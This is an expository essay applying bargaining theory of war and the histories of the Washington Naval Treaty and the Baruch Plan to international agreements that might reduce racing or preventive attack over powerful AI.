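# Agreements that reduce the incentive to race, sabotage or attack in the development of powerful AI

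## Why rivals race or attack when a deal would leave both better off

Agreements to limit a powerful technology are a form of arms control, in which rivals accept restrictions on what they build, how fast they build it or how they use it, so that each has less to fear from the others. States made such agreements about battleships, nuclear weapons and missile defences in the twentieth century. In the 2020s, researchers and officials began to ask whether similar agreements could work for artificial intelligence (AI). They were worried about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers think the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the country could impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead of them.

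A country that expects a rival to develop powerful AI first has several dangerous options. It may race, developing the technology faster or less safely than it would if its rivals held back. It may sabotage the rival's programme, damaging it deliberately but stopping short of open war. Or it may launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects the rival to be much stronger later. All of these waste something that both sides value, so there should be an agreement that both would prefer. Yet rivals so often fail to reach such an agreement, or to keep it. Political scientists have explained this failure most fully for war, and much of their explanation also applies to racing and sabotage.

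### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out the bargaining model of war, which is the usual starting point. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

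The same holds for states. Suppose country A would win a war against country B with probability p, and each country's cost of fighting is a share of the prize. A will accept any share larger than p minus its own cost, and B will let A have any share smaller than p plus B's cost. The deals between those two points make up the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, which is what the states save by not fighting. A lopsided balance of power shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A would win nine times out of ten, A can insist on at least $70 of the $100, and B still does better by giving way than by fighting.

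Given this result, an explanation of a war has to show what kept the two governments from a settlement inside the range. Some familiar explanations are therefore incomplete, such as that no world government exists to stop wars, or that one side stood to gain more from war than it would lose.

### Three obstacles, or perhaps two

One obstacle is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they gain by misleading each other. If both players in the $100 game felt sure of victory, each would hold out for $80 and no split could satisfy both. Talking does not easily solve this. Fearon recounts that in 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how much its own army had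 improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and explaining how it meant to win might have spoiled the plan.

AI may make such disagreements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that the tests for them are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same programme and reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

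Another obstacle to a deal is a prize that cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon thought indivisibility was a weak explanation for war in practice, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation. War over an indivisible prize is like a destructive lottery. Drawing lots with the same odds would leave both sides better off, but the loser could refuse to accept the result. A decisive strategic advantage looks like an indivisible prize, since two rivals cannot both hold it. On Powell's reasoning, the obstacle to a deal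 is that nobody could hold the winner to a promise to share what the advantage brings.

That difficulty is the commitment problem, and it matters most for what follows. A deal fails because one side will have reason to break it later and cannot bind itself now to keep it. This can happen even when both governments understand each other perfectly and want to avoid a war. In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack without expecting its rival to attack one day, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival has grown. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but everyone could see that a stronger Russia would have reason to push harder there. Fearon does not claim that this problem alone caused the war, but it made German leaders more willing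 to risk one.

*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon had conceded part of this point by noting that hidden information and the absence of an enforcer are always present, while war is not. The theory can still identify factors that make war more or less likely, and an agreement can try to change those factors.

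### Prevention and pre-emption

A preventive attack targets a rival that will be stronger in some years, while a pre-emptive attack targets one that may strike at any moment, when whoever moves first is more likely to win. Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

Suppose that in the $100 game, the side that strikes first wins three times out of four. Striking first is then worth $55 to either player ($75 less the $20 cost of fighting), and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. In general, peace cannot hold when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, measured as a share of the prize. Fearon doubted that history offers pure cases. He noted that even in July 1914, leaders did not conclude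 that the advantage of striking first made peace impossible under any terms, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. More often, a first-strike advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes the other obstacles to agreement worse.

Writers on AI often mix up "preemptive" and "preventive" war. Miles Brundage's chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to keep a rival from gaining a future capability, which in the older terminology is preventive war. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Forces that can survive a surprise attack remove the reason to preempt, but they do little to reassure a country that fears how powerful its rival will be in five years.

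### A worked example

Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 100 today and 1,000 later, and A is pulling ahead. A war today would do 100 worth of damage to each side. Each would have a one-half chance of winning, and the winner would keep the whole prize from then on. Fighting today is therefore worth 450 to each country (half of 1,100, minus 100).

Now suppose B waits. By the later date, A would win a war with probability 0.95, and each side would lose only 20 in the fighting. A could then secure 930 by fighting (0.95 times 1,000, less 20), so it will accept no less in a bargain. That leaves B at most 70 of the later prize. Even if A also hands over all of today's 100, B gets only 170 from peace, compared with 450 from war now, so it attacks.

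The war leaves both sides worse off, by their own standards, than a deal could have. It destroys 200 units of value that they could have shared, and A, whose growing strength caused the war, ends up with an expected 450 when it might have had much more.

A binding promise would prevent war. If A gives B 50 today and promises 400 of the later prize, B gets 450, as much as it could expect from war, and a little more would make peace strictly better for B. A keeps 650. But once A is strong, B could expect only 30 from a war, so A could use the threat of war to take up to 970 of the later prize instead of the 600 it agreed to keep. Unless A would lose more than the extra 370 by breaking its promise, B has no reason to believe the promise today. Handing over more in advance would not solve the problem, because only 100 is available now, far less than the 450 B could expect from war.

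The other remedy is to limit how strong A becomes. If A's later chance of winning stays at or below 0.67, A can secure no more than 650 by fighting, which leaves up to 350 for B. With today's 100, B can get 450 in total, so it no longer gains by attacking. A also benefits, because it can expect 650 in peace but only 450 from war. A rising power can therefore have a selfish reason to limit its own strength. European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, a practice called "compensation". Fearon interprets this as a way to weaken the rivals' motive for a preventive war.

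### How large a shift is too large

Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. Write A₀ for what A can secure by fighting now, A₁ for what it can secure by fighting in the next period, B₀ for what B can secure by fighting now, V for everything there is to divide, and δ for the weight (at most 1) that both sides put on the next period. Bargaining breaks down if

δA₁ − A₀ > V − (A₀ + B₀).

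The left side is the shift in power from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after A and B have each received as much as they could get by fighting. War occurs when the shift is larger than the surplus, because A then cannot credibly offer B enough to make waiting worthwhile. In the example, δ is 1, the shift is 480 (930 minus 450) and the surplus is 200 (1,100 minus 900). If A's later chance is held at 0.67, both the shift and the surplus are 200.

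The condition concerns how much power shifts in each period, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. A rise in power that would provoke war if it took one year may pass peacefully if it takes twenty. Powell also showed that first-strike advantages fit the same pattern. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the advantage of striking first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

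In a third case, rivals bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. Finland refused to cede some small islands to Stalin in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that the parties to such disputes can settle step by step if small concessions change the odds of war only a little, and that the danger comes when one concession abruptly shifts the balance of power. Compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models, is also a source of strength, so an agreement that moves a great deal of it at once could cause the shift it was meant to prevent.

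Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would cause a large shift in power only if military capability jumped suddenly rather than rising gradually and the leader could undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Fearon, writing in the Perry World House volume thirty years after his original article, thinks this unlikely. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even a near-perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in. If he is right, the left side of Powell's inequality is small, and neither a race nor an attack makes sense.

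His argument is strong on what a lead in AI could achieve but weaker on what frightened governments might believe, and the model depends on those beliefs. As Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a technically impossible threat can still provoke preventive action if the other side thinks it is real. How likely such action is remains disputed. Burdette and Demelash set out the variables involved in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and Patell and Guest place that line of work at the sceptical end of the debate. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an attack is likely because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Yet they add that the United States risked nuclear war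 over Cuba, and that open signs of runaway progress in a rival's AI could make an attack more likely.

### Two games that look alike

Most decisions in a technology race are about whether to hold back or press on, not whether to go to war. Each side chooses largely without seeing what the other does. Two simple games describe this choice, and they lead to very different advice. In the tables, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

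The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The trust game, also known as the stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game differ only in what a side gets by racing while the other holds back, which is 12 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each, when they would have got 10 each if both had held back. In the trust game, a side does best by holding back if it expects the other to hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

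Researchers differ on which of these games describes AI. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies the prisoner's dilemma to the United States and China. Each country may push ahead for fear of handing the other a decisive edge, though RAND also allows that both might judge the dangers of haste to outweigh the benefits of coming first. Katzke and Futerman, whose payoffs appear in the second table, argue that superintelligence is a trust game. They say a winner would have had to avoid war with an alarmed rival, keep control of the system it had built, and survive the concentration of power at home. Few governments that understood this would want to win. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.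 Which game applies therefore depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is to its own maker, and governments may disagree about that without knowing it.

Verification, the means by which each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement, also serves a different purpose in each game. In the trust game it only has to reassure. With the payoffs above, a country does better to hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still suffice. That conclusion depends heavily on the score of 0 for being left behind. They assume that states put survival first and rate being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind scores minus 100 instead, the game is still a trust game, but a country needs to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival is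 holding back before it does the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes no difference, because a side that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. Verification helps only if the rival discovers cheating in time to respond, before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. Suppose the rival then resumes the race, and the cheat ends up with 1 instead of 12. A side would do worse on average by cheating than by complying if the chance of timely discovery were above about 18 per cent.

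Fearon was sceptical of the trust game for a different reason. He thought that if coordination were the only problem, two states could solve it by talking. If they talk and keep racing, it is more likely that at least one of them doubts the other's payoffs, or that the temptation to defect (to break the agreement, openly or in secret) is larger than either admits.

### What an agreement can change

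An agreement can change any of these quantities. It can shrink the prize for winning, though in the worked example the later prize would have to fall from 1,000 to about 378 before B stopped wanting to attack. An agreement can also slow the shift, as the cap of 0.67 does.

It can also make an attack less likely to succeed or more damaging to the attacker. B would stay at peace if its chance of winning today fell from one half to just under a quarter, or if its losses from a war today rose from 100 to 380. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend something similar, urging the United States to make its AI systems more resilient. But this protection keeps the peace by taking away B's leverage. B would get at most 170, compared with the 450 the cap would let it have, so it has little reason to agree to those terms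 unless it receives something in return.

Revealing information helps when B overestimates A's later chance of winning. If that chance would really be 0.6, and A could prove it, B could get up to 520 by waiting and would not attack. But Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, on whose work Katzke and Futerman draw, argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to show compliance may also expose secrets that a rival could use. Katzke and Futerman think verifying an agreement on superintelligence would expose fewer secrets, because a project to build it would need huge data centres that outsiders can see and that need not be near military systems. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less compute.

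Finally, an agreement can try to bind the winner by making A lose more from breaking its promise than the 370 it stands to gain. Signals that require a sacrifice to send may help, but Patell and Guest warn that a penalty that seems heavy today may seem trivial to a country once it has overwhelming power.

Any agreement of this kind raises three questions: what each side gains by breaking it, how soon the other side would know, and what each side is left with if it ends (its breakdown position). The breakdown position is easy to neglect while an agreement is working. Suppose A can prepare quietly under a cap and return to odds of 0.95 the day after the cap lapses. B can then hope for at most 70 of the later prize, and if it foresees this, it may prefer to attack before signing.

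## The Washington Naval Treaty and the limits on battleships

In the early twentieth century, the leading naval powers twice raced to build battleships. Britain and Germany tried to negotiate an end to the first race and failed. The United States, Britain and Japan ended the second with a treaty that nearly halted battleship building for almost fifteen years. Navies could count each other's battleships in both cases, so the different outcomes depended mainly on what each side asked the other to give up.

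### The bargain that failed in 1912

With its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, Germany set out to build two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships) for every three in the British fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, wanted a fleet dangerous enough that Britain would accept Germany as an equal world power rather than fight it.

Britain instead built faster than Germany. According to John Maurer (2014), it launched 29 capital ships to Germany's 17 between 1908 and 1912, while the German naval budget nearly doubled and the British one grew by more than 40 per cent. *The Making of a Naval Race*, by Dirk Bönker in 1914-1918-online, counts 45 modern British capital ships in service or under construction at the outbreak of war in 1914 and 26 German ones, which left Germany short of even the two-to-three ratio it had sought.

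In February 1912 the British government sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to look for a settlement. Britain wanted Germany to accept British naval superiority and to drop or slow a planned expansion of its fleet. In return it offered help with German colonial ambitions and an exchange of promises not to attack. Germany wanted Britain to stay out of a European war. According to *German Diplomacy*, a wartime news report in the Papers Past archive, the first German draft would have bound each country to "at least a benevolent neutrality" whenever the other was at war.

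Britain could not accept Germany's demand for neutrality, because it would have had to stand aside while Germany attacked France and perhaps seized Calais and Boulogne, just across the Channel from England. Britain also had obligations to Belgium, Portugal and Japan. It would promise only not to make or join an unprovoked attack on Germany. Germany later softened its demand so that neutrality would depend on who had been the aggressor, as *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* recounts, but Britain still refused.

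Germany had its own reasons for holding out. The fleet was how it put pressure on Britain, and a British promise not to make "unprovoked" attacks left Britain to judge what counted as provocation. Tirpitz, who had the Kaiser's support, could block any deal he disliked, and he offered little beyond a slower timetable for building ships.

The deal also had a commitment problem. Germany would have given up ships straight away, while Britain would have had to honour a pledge of neutrality in some future war, just when it had most reason to break it. Britain was already winning the race and could stay ahead by spending more. A deal was therefore worth roughly the money it would save Britain, which was far too little to justify promising neutrality in a European war.

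In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, made Germany an offer with no political terms. He told Parliament that if Germany built none of the three capital ships it planned for 1913, Britain would cancel five of its own. He proposed similar "naval holidays" twice more in 1913, and estimated that one of them would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years. Neither side would have had to sign anything, but a holiday would have kept Germany's navy second to Britain's, and the Kaiser answered that it "would only be possible between allies". Bönker dismisses the later talk of holidays as propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill was sincere, as the German ambassador in London did at the time, but adds that the offers also helped Churchill win over Liberals who disliked his naval budgets.

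### What the powers agreed in 1922

After the First World War, the victors began a new naval arms race. In 1921 the United States had fifteen capital ships under construction, Britain was planning four huge ones, and Japan had just launched the *Mutsu*, then the largest battleship in the world. President Warren Harding invited the main naval powers to Washington, where his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by naming the ships he wanted each navy to give up.

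In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Hughes argued that the powers could not regulate the competition, because each building programme provoked another, and that they had to end it at once. The United States offered to scrap all fifteen of its unfinished ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and fifteen older ones. Together the three largest navies would give up 1,878,043 tons of ships, according to The Tampa Times on the day of his speech.

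Five powers signed the treaty in February 1922. The table compares Hughes's opening proposal with the limits in the final text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Tons to scrap or cancel (Hughes's proposal) | Capital ships kept at first | Ceiling on capital ships (tons) | Ceiling on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
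| United States | 845,740 | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 583,375 | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | none | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | none | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings for the United States, Britain and Japan were in the ratio 5:5:3. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, but Japan insisted on keeping it. In compensation, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. No signatory could begin building a capital ship until November 1931, except for the two British ships and a small allowance for France and Italy.

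The treaty required each navy to strip the ships it was scrapping of guns, ammunition and fire-control instruments within six months of the treaty taking effect. Within eighteen months, the navy had to sink them, break them up or, in one case per navy, turn them into targets. A country that later abandoned the treaty would therefore have to start new ships from the keel up. If the treaty collapsed, all the navies would be in much the same position in the short run, but in the long run the United States could build far more ships than Japan if it chose to.

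### Freezing the bases

In Article XIX of the treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, and not to expand the repair facilities or coastal defences already there. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong but not Singapore, which lay just outside the area it covered. Japan accepted the freeze on Formosa (now Taiwan) and on the island chains to the north and south of its main islands.

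A fleet of that period depended on bases for fuel, dry docks and repairs, and a battleship damaged far from one might be lost. Manila is more than 5,000 miles from Hawaii, so an American fleet crossing the Pacific to fight Japan would have arrived worn down, with nowhere nearby to repair its ships. Japan had 60 per cent of the American tonnage, so the two fleets would have been equal once the Americans had lost two-fifths of their strength on the way. A Japanese fleet attacking Hawaii would have faced the same long voyage and started with the smaller force.

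The tonnage limits slowed the race, but they did not by themselves make an attack less attractive, because two small fleets can fight as readily as two large ones. Article XIX made an attack less attractive by reducing what each side could expect to gain from it. In terms of Powell's inequality, the article increased the surplus from peace, so power could shift further before war became worthwhile.

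The pledge on bases also led Japan to accept the lower figure in the 5:3 ratio, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. But because foreign fleets could no longer easily operate near Japan, the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong became hard to protect. The three powers had made themselves safer from one another partly at the expense of China, which no foreign fleet could now help without great risk.

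### Why this bargain worked

Battleships were unusually well suited to a treaty. Each took years to build, in a dockyard that foreign attachés could watch. Hughes's naval experts advised him that the tonnage of capital ships was a fair measure of a navy's overall strength. The signatories promised to tell one another when they authorised a new ship, when they laid its keel and how large it would be, but they gave nobody a right to inspect. Counting was never perfect, and in 1909 the British had suspected Germany of secretly speeding up its construction. Still, a country could hardly have hidden an extra battleship until it was ready to fight, so the others would have had time to start their own.

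The governments also had financial reasons to disarm. Harding told the delegates that the cost of armaments should persuade them if finer sentiments did not. Britain had come out of the war with a weakened economy and an empire it struggled to police. Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, had concluded that his country could not afford an unlimited race with the United States. Britain and Japan both had more to gain from stopping than Britain had in 1912, when it could still pay to stay ahead.

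The political terms had changed too. In 1912 Germany had asked Britain to loosen its ties with France as a condition of a naval deal. In Washington, Britain and Japan did give up their twenty-year alliance, but they replaced it with agreements that included the United States and the other powers with interests in East Asia.

An American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was also reading the Japanese delegates' telegrams, so Hughes knew more than they realised. The U.S. Army credits Yardley's team with deciphering or translating nearly 5,000 messages from the various delegations over a few months. Japan was asking for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but its government had told its delegates they could accept 60 if they had to. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a short history by the US National Security Agency, rates the decrypts as of "mixed importance", since some arrived after the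 newspapers had the story, but concludes that they helped the Americans hold Japan to its minimum.

Fearon's theory treats hidden information as an obstacle to agreement, and here the United States had secretly removed that obstacle by reading Japan's telegrams. This probably affected the terms more than whether the powers reached a deal. Japan would have accepted 60 per cent as a last resort anyway, but reading the telegrams gave Hughes the confidence to insist on that figure without fearing that Japan would walk out. Yardley published the story in 1931 and the book sold well abroad, which probably made the treaty harder to defend in Japan.

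### The race moves to other ships

Hughes also proposed limits on smaller warships. The United States and Britain would each have been allowed 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, while Japan would have been allowed 270,000 and 54,000 tons. France rejected the submarine limits, and Britain then refused to restrict the ships it would need to hunt submarines. As a result, the treaty limited ships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

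All three leading navies soon treated the treaty's maximum for cruisers as a target and began building ships of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, a type that had barely existed before. In 1927 they met in Geneva to limit cruisers but failed to agree. Britain wanted many small cruisers to guard its trade routes, while the United States preferred fewer, larger ones with the range to cross the Pacific, partly because Article XIX had left it without good bases in the western Pacific.

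The treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, but let each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have had to scrap. Japan eventually converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, both of which had been on Hughes's list of ships to destroy. In December 1941 their aircraft took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. Hughes had proposed no limit on naval aircraft, arguing that navies could easily adapt civilian ones.

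In his foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Ernest May recalls that the political scientist Hedley Bull later warned American and Soviet negotiators that limits on long-range nuclear missiles alone would push both countries into other weapons. A limit on large AI training runs might similarly push developers towards methods that need less compute. The danger is greatest when the unlimited weapon can do the same job as the limited one. Cruisers could not fight battleships on equal terms, so the shift to cruisers weakened the treaty without making it pointless. Carriers were a far more serious problem, because by 1941 their aircraft could sink battleships.

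In 1930 the powers met again in London. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936 and cut the American, British and Japanese navies to 15, 15 and 9 capital ships. The three countries also accepted limits on every important class of smaller warship. The United States could have 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Japan was allowed about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in destroyers and smaller cruisers, and parity in submarines at 52,700 tons each. France and Italy did not accept these new limits, so the treaty let the other three exceed them if shipbuilding by a country outside them posed a threat.

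Cheating was easier with the smaller ships. Countries could count each other's cruisers but could not weigh them, and some Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. These violations gave a modest advantage and could stay hidden for years. An extra battleship would have given a larger advantage, but rivals would have noticed it almost at once.

### How the limits ended

Japan left the treaty openly and according to its terms. The 1922 treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, which would end it for all members. Japanese naval officers had been divided over the treaty from the start, and by the early 1930s its opponents were the stronger faction. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. At a last conference in London, it demanded equality with the United States and Britain, failed to get it and walked out in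 January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March, but it restricted only the size and armament of ships, not their total tonnage.

Building resumed at once. Between the Washington conference and the end of 1936, Britain had laid down only two new battleships, and the United States and Japan had laid down none that they finished. Britain laid down two more on 1 January 1937, the first day it could, and the United States and Japan each began one later that year. The Japanese ship was the *Yamato*, which at more than 60,000 tons was far above the old limit. Its designers had started work in 1934, while the treaty was still in force. Japan's rivals learned from its two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, but little about what it would build.

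With the limits gone, the naval balance depended on industry, and Japan's was much weaker than America's. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70 per cent. Japanese planners could see that their navy would never again be as strong relative to the American one as it was in 1941, and the American oil embargo that summer gave them even less time. The attack on Pearl Harbor had several causes, but it had a strong preventive motive, which the naval race that Japan itself had reopened helped create.

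### Did the treaty prevent a war?

Early admirers credited the treaty with averting a new arms race, and few historians dispute this. Harold and Margaret Sprout, who wrote the first serious history of the conference in 1940, agreed but thought the treaty had also raised false hopes. They argued that the democracies had relied too much on goodwill and had been slow to give up on it.

It is harder to show that the treaty prevented a war. American and Japanese relations were deteriorating in 1921, but there is little evidence that either government was close to fighting. There is a better case that the treaty postponed a war, since the two fleets did not fight while the limits lasted but did within five years of their ending. The timing does not prove that the treaty caused the delay, because other supports for the peace of the 1920s were failing as well. May argues that the international order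 of that decade depended on the American economy and collapsed when the economy did. Japan had already seized Manchuria in 1931, while the naval treaties were in full force. The limits did nothing to stop a land campaign in China, and the freeze on bases made outside help less likely.

The most serious criticism of the treaty is that it helped Japan. In their introduction, Goldstein and Maurer argue that because of the limits, Britain and the United States did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s. British shipyards and armour works had certainly shrunk a great deal after fifteen years with hardly any orders for battleships. Yet the United States did not build all that the treaties allowed. It laid down no destroyers between 1922 and 1931, though no treaty limited them before 1930. In 1939, when Article XIX no longer applied, Congress refused to pay for improvements to the harbour at Guam.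 Tight budgets and public reluctance would probably have kept the American fleet small even without a treaty. The limits also held Japan to 60 per cent of the American level in battleships at a time when its navy wanted more and Congress was unwilling to compete.

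## The Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and trading technology for abstention

At the Washington conference, each of the leading navies had battleships to give up. When governments began to discuss limits on nuclear weapons in 1946, only the United States had any, and the Soviet Union was trying to build its own. The talks broke down largely over which country would give something up first. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Two researchers have since turned that exchange into a model of how rivals might avoid a race in AI.

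### International ownership of the atom

Early in 1946 the US State Department asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. Historians usually call their answer, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the two men who oversaw the work. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants did not think inspection alone could work. Uranium from the same mine can end up in a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended.

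The consultants proposed instead that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant. Countries could still have power stations and research laboratories under licence. The authority would spread its own plants over many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a large advantage if the authority collapsed and governments seized whatever it had on their territory.

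President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) kept the idea of an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous activity, but left more of the mining to private companies. He argued that cheating would be easy to recognise because only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so any other such plant would be a clear sign of a violation, whatever its owners said it was for.

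Baruch worried that a country that seized one of the authority's plants on its territory could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years. He therefore wanted governments to fix the penalties in advance and give up their veto over them. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union, block a punishment. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only after the system of control was working.

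### Why neither side would go first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the steps in the opposite order. Governments would first ban the production, storage and use of atomic weapons, and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would have six months to pass laws against violations. A committee would work out how to check compliance, and the veto would stay.

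Gromyko defended this order two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He argued that control made sense only as a way to enforce a ban, so governments had to agree on the ban first. He also denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national courts. According to *Atomic Energy*, a press report from July 1946, he expected the Security Council to impose sanctions if necessary. But the Soviet Union could have used its veto to block any sanctions against itself.

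Under either plan, one side would have been exposed if the process had stopped halfway. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium. If the United States had walked out after that survey, it would have kept its bombs and learned where the Soviet deposits were. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. The United States wanted information about both before it decided whether to continue. Wallace also warned Truman that inspections could help an attacker find Soviet nuclear plants. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs through most of the process.

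Gromyko's order of steps would have left the Americans vulnerable. They had sent most of their army home and, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, saw the bomb as their answer to Soviet troops in Europe. Three months after the ban took effect, they would have had no bombs left. They would still have had the factories and engineers to build more, but perhaps no inspectors to tell them whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

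Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better order of steps would have solved this. Only one side had the bomb, so almost any order would have left one side or the other vulnerable for a time. They also find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans without seeming a mortal threat to Moscow. They think any one of several reasons would have been enough to make the talks fail. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last.

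Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes archived Soviet cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. He did so after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. The proposal may have been meant only to strengthen the Soviet argument. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. The order of the steps gave each government a good reason to refuse the other's plan, but they might have refused a fairer one too.

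The negotiators spent a great deal of time on the veto, probably more than it deserved. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Abolishing the veto would not have made a war with the Soviet Union any less destructive.

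At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a newspaper story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, Gromyko asked again that morning for an early ban, but under the report a ban had to be part of a comprehensive treaty on control. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The number of nuclear weapons in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

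### The case for attacking first

While the United States alone had the bomb, some prominent people in America and Britain wanted to use force to keep it that way. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. The political theorist James Burnham recommended subversion and, if that failed, air strikes on Soviet military targets. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed telling Moscow that if it did not accept the Baruch Plan, the United States would drop atomic bombs on its nuclear facilities.

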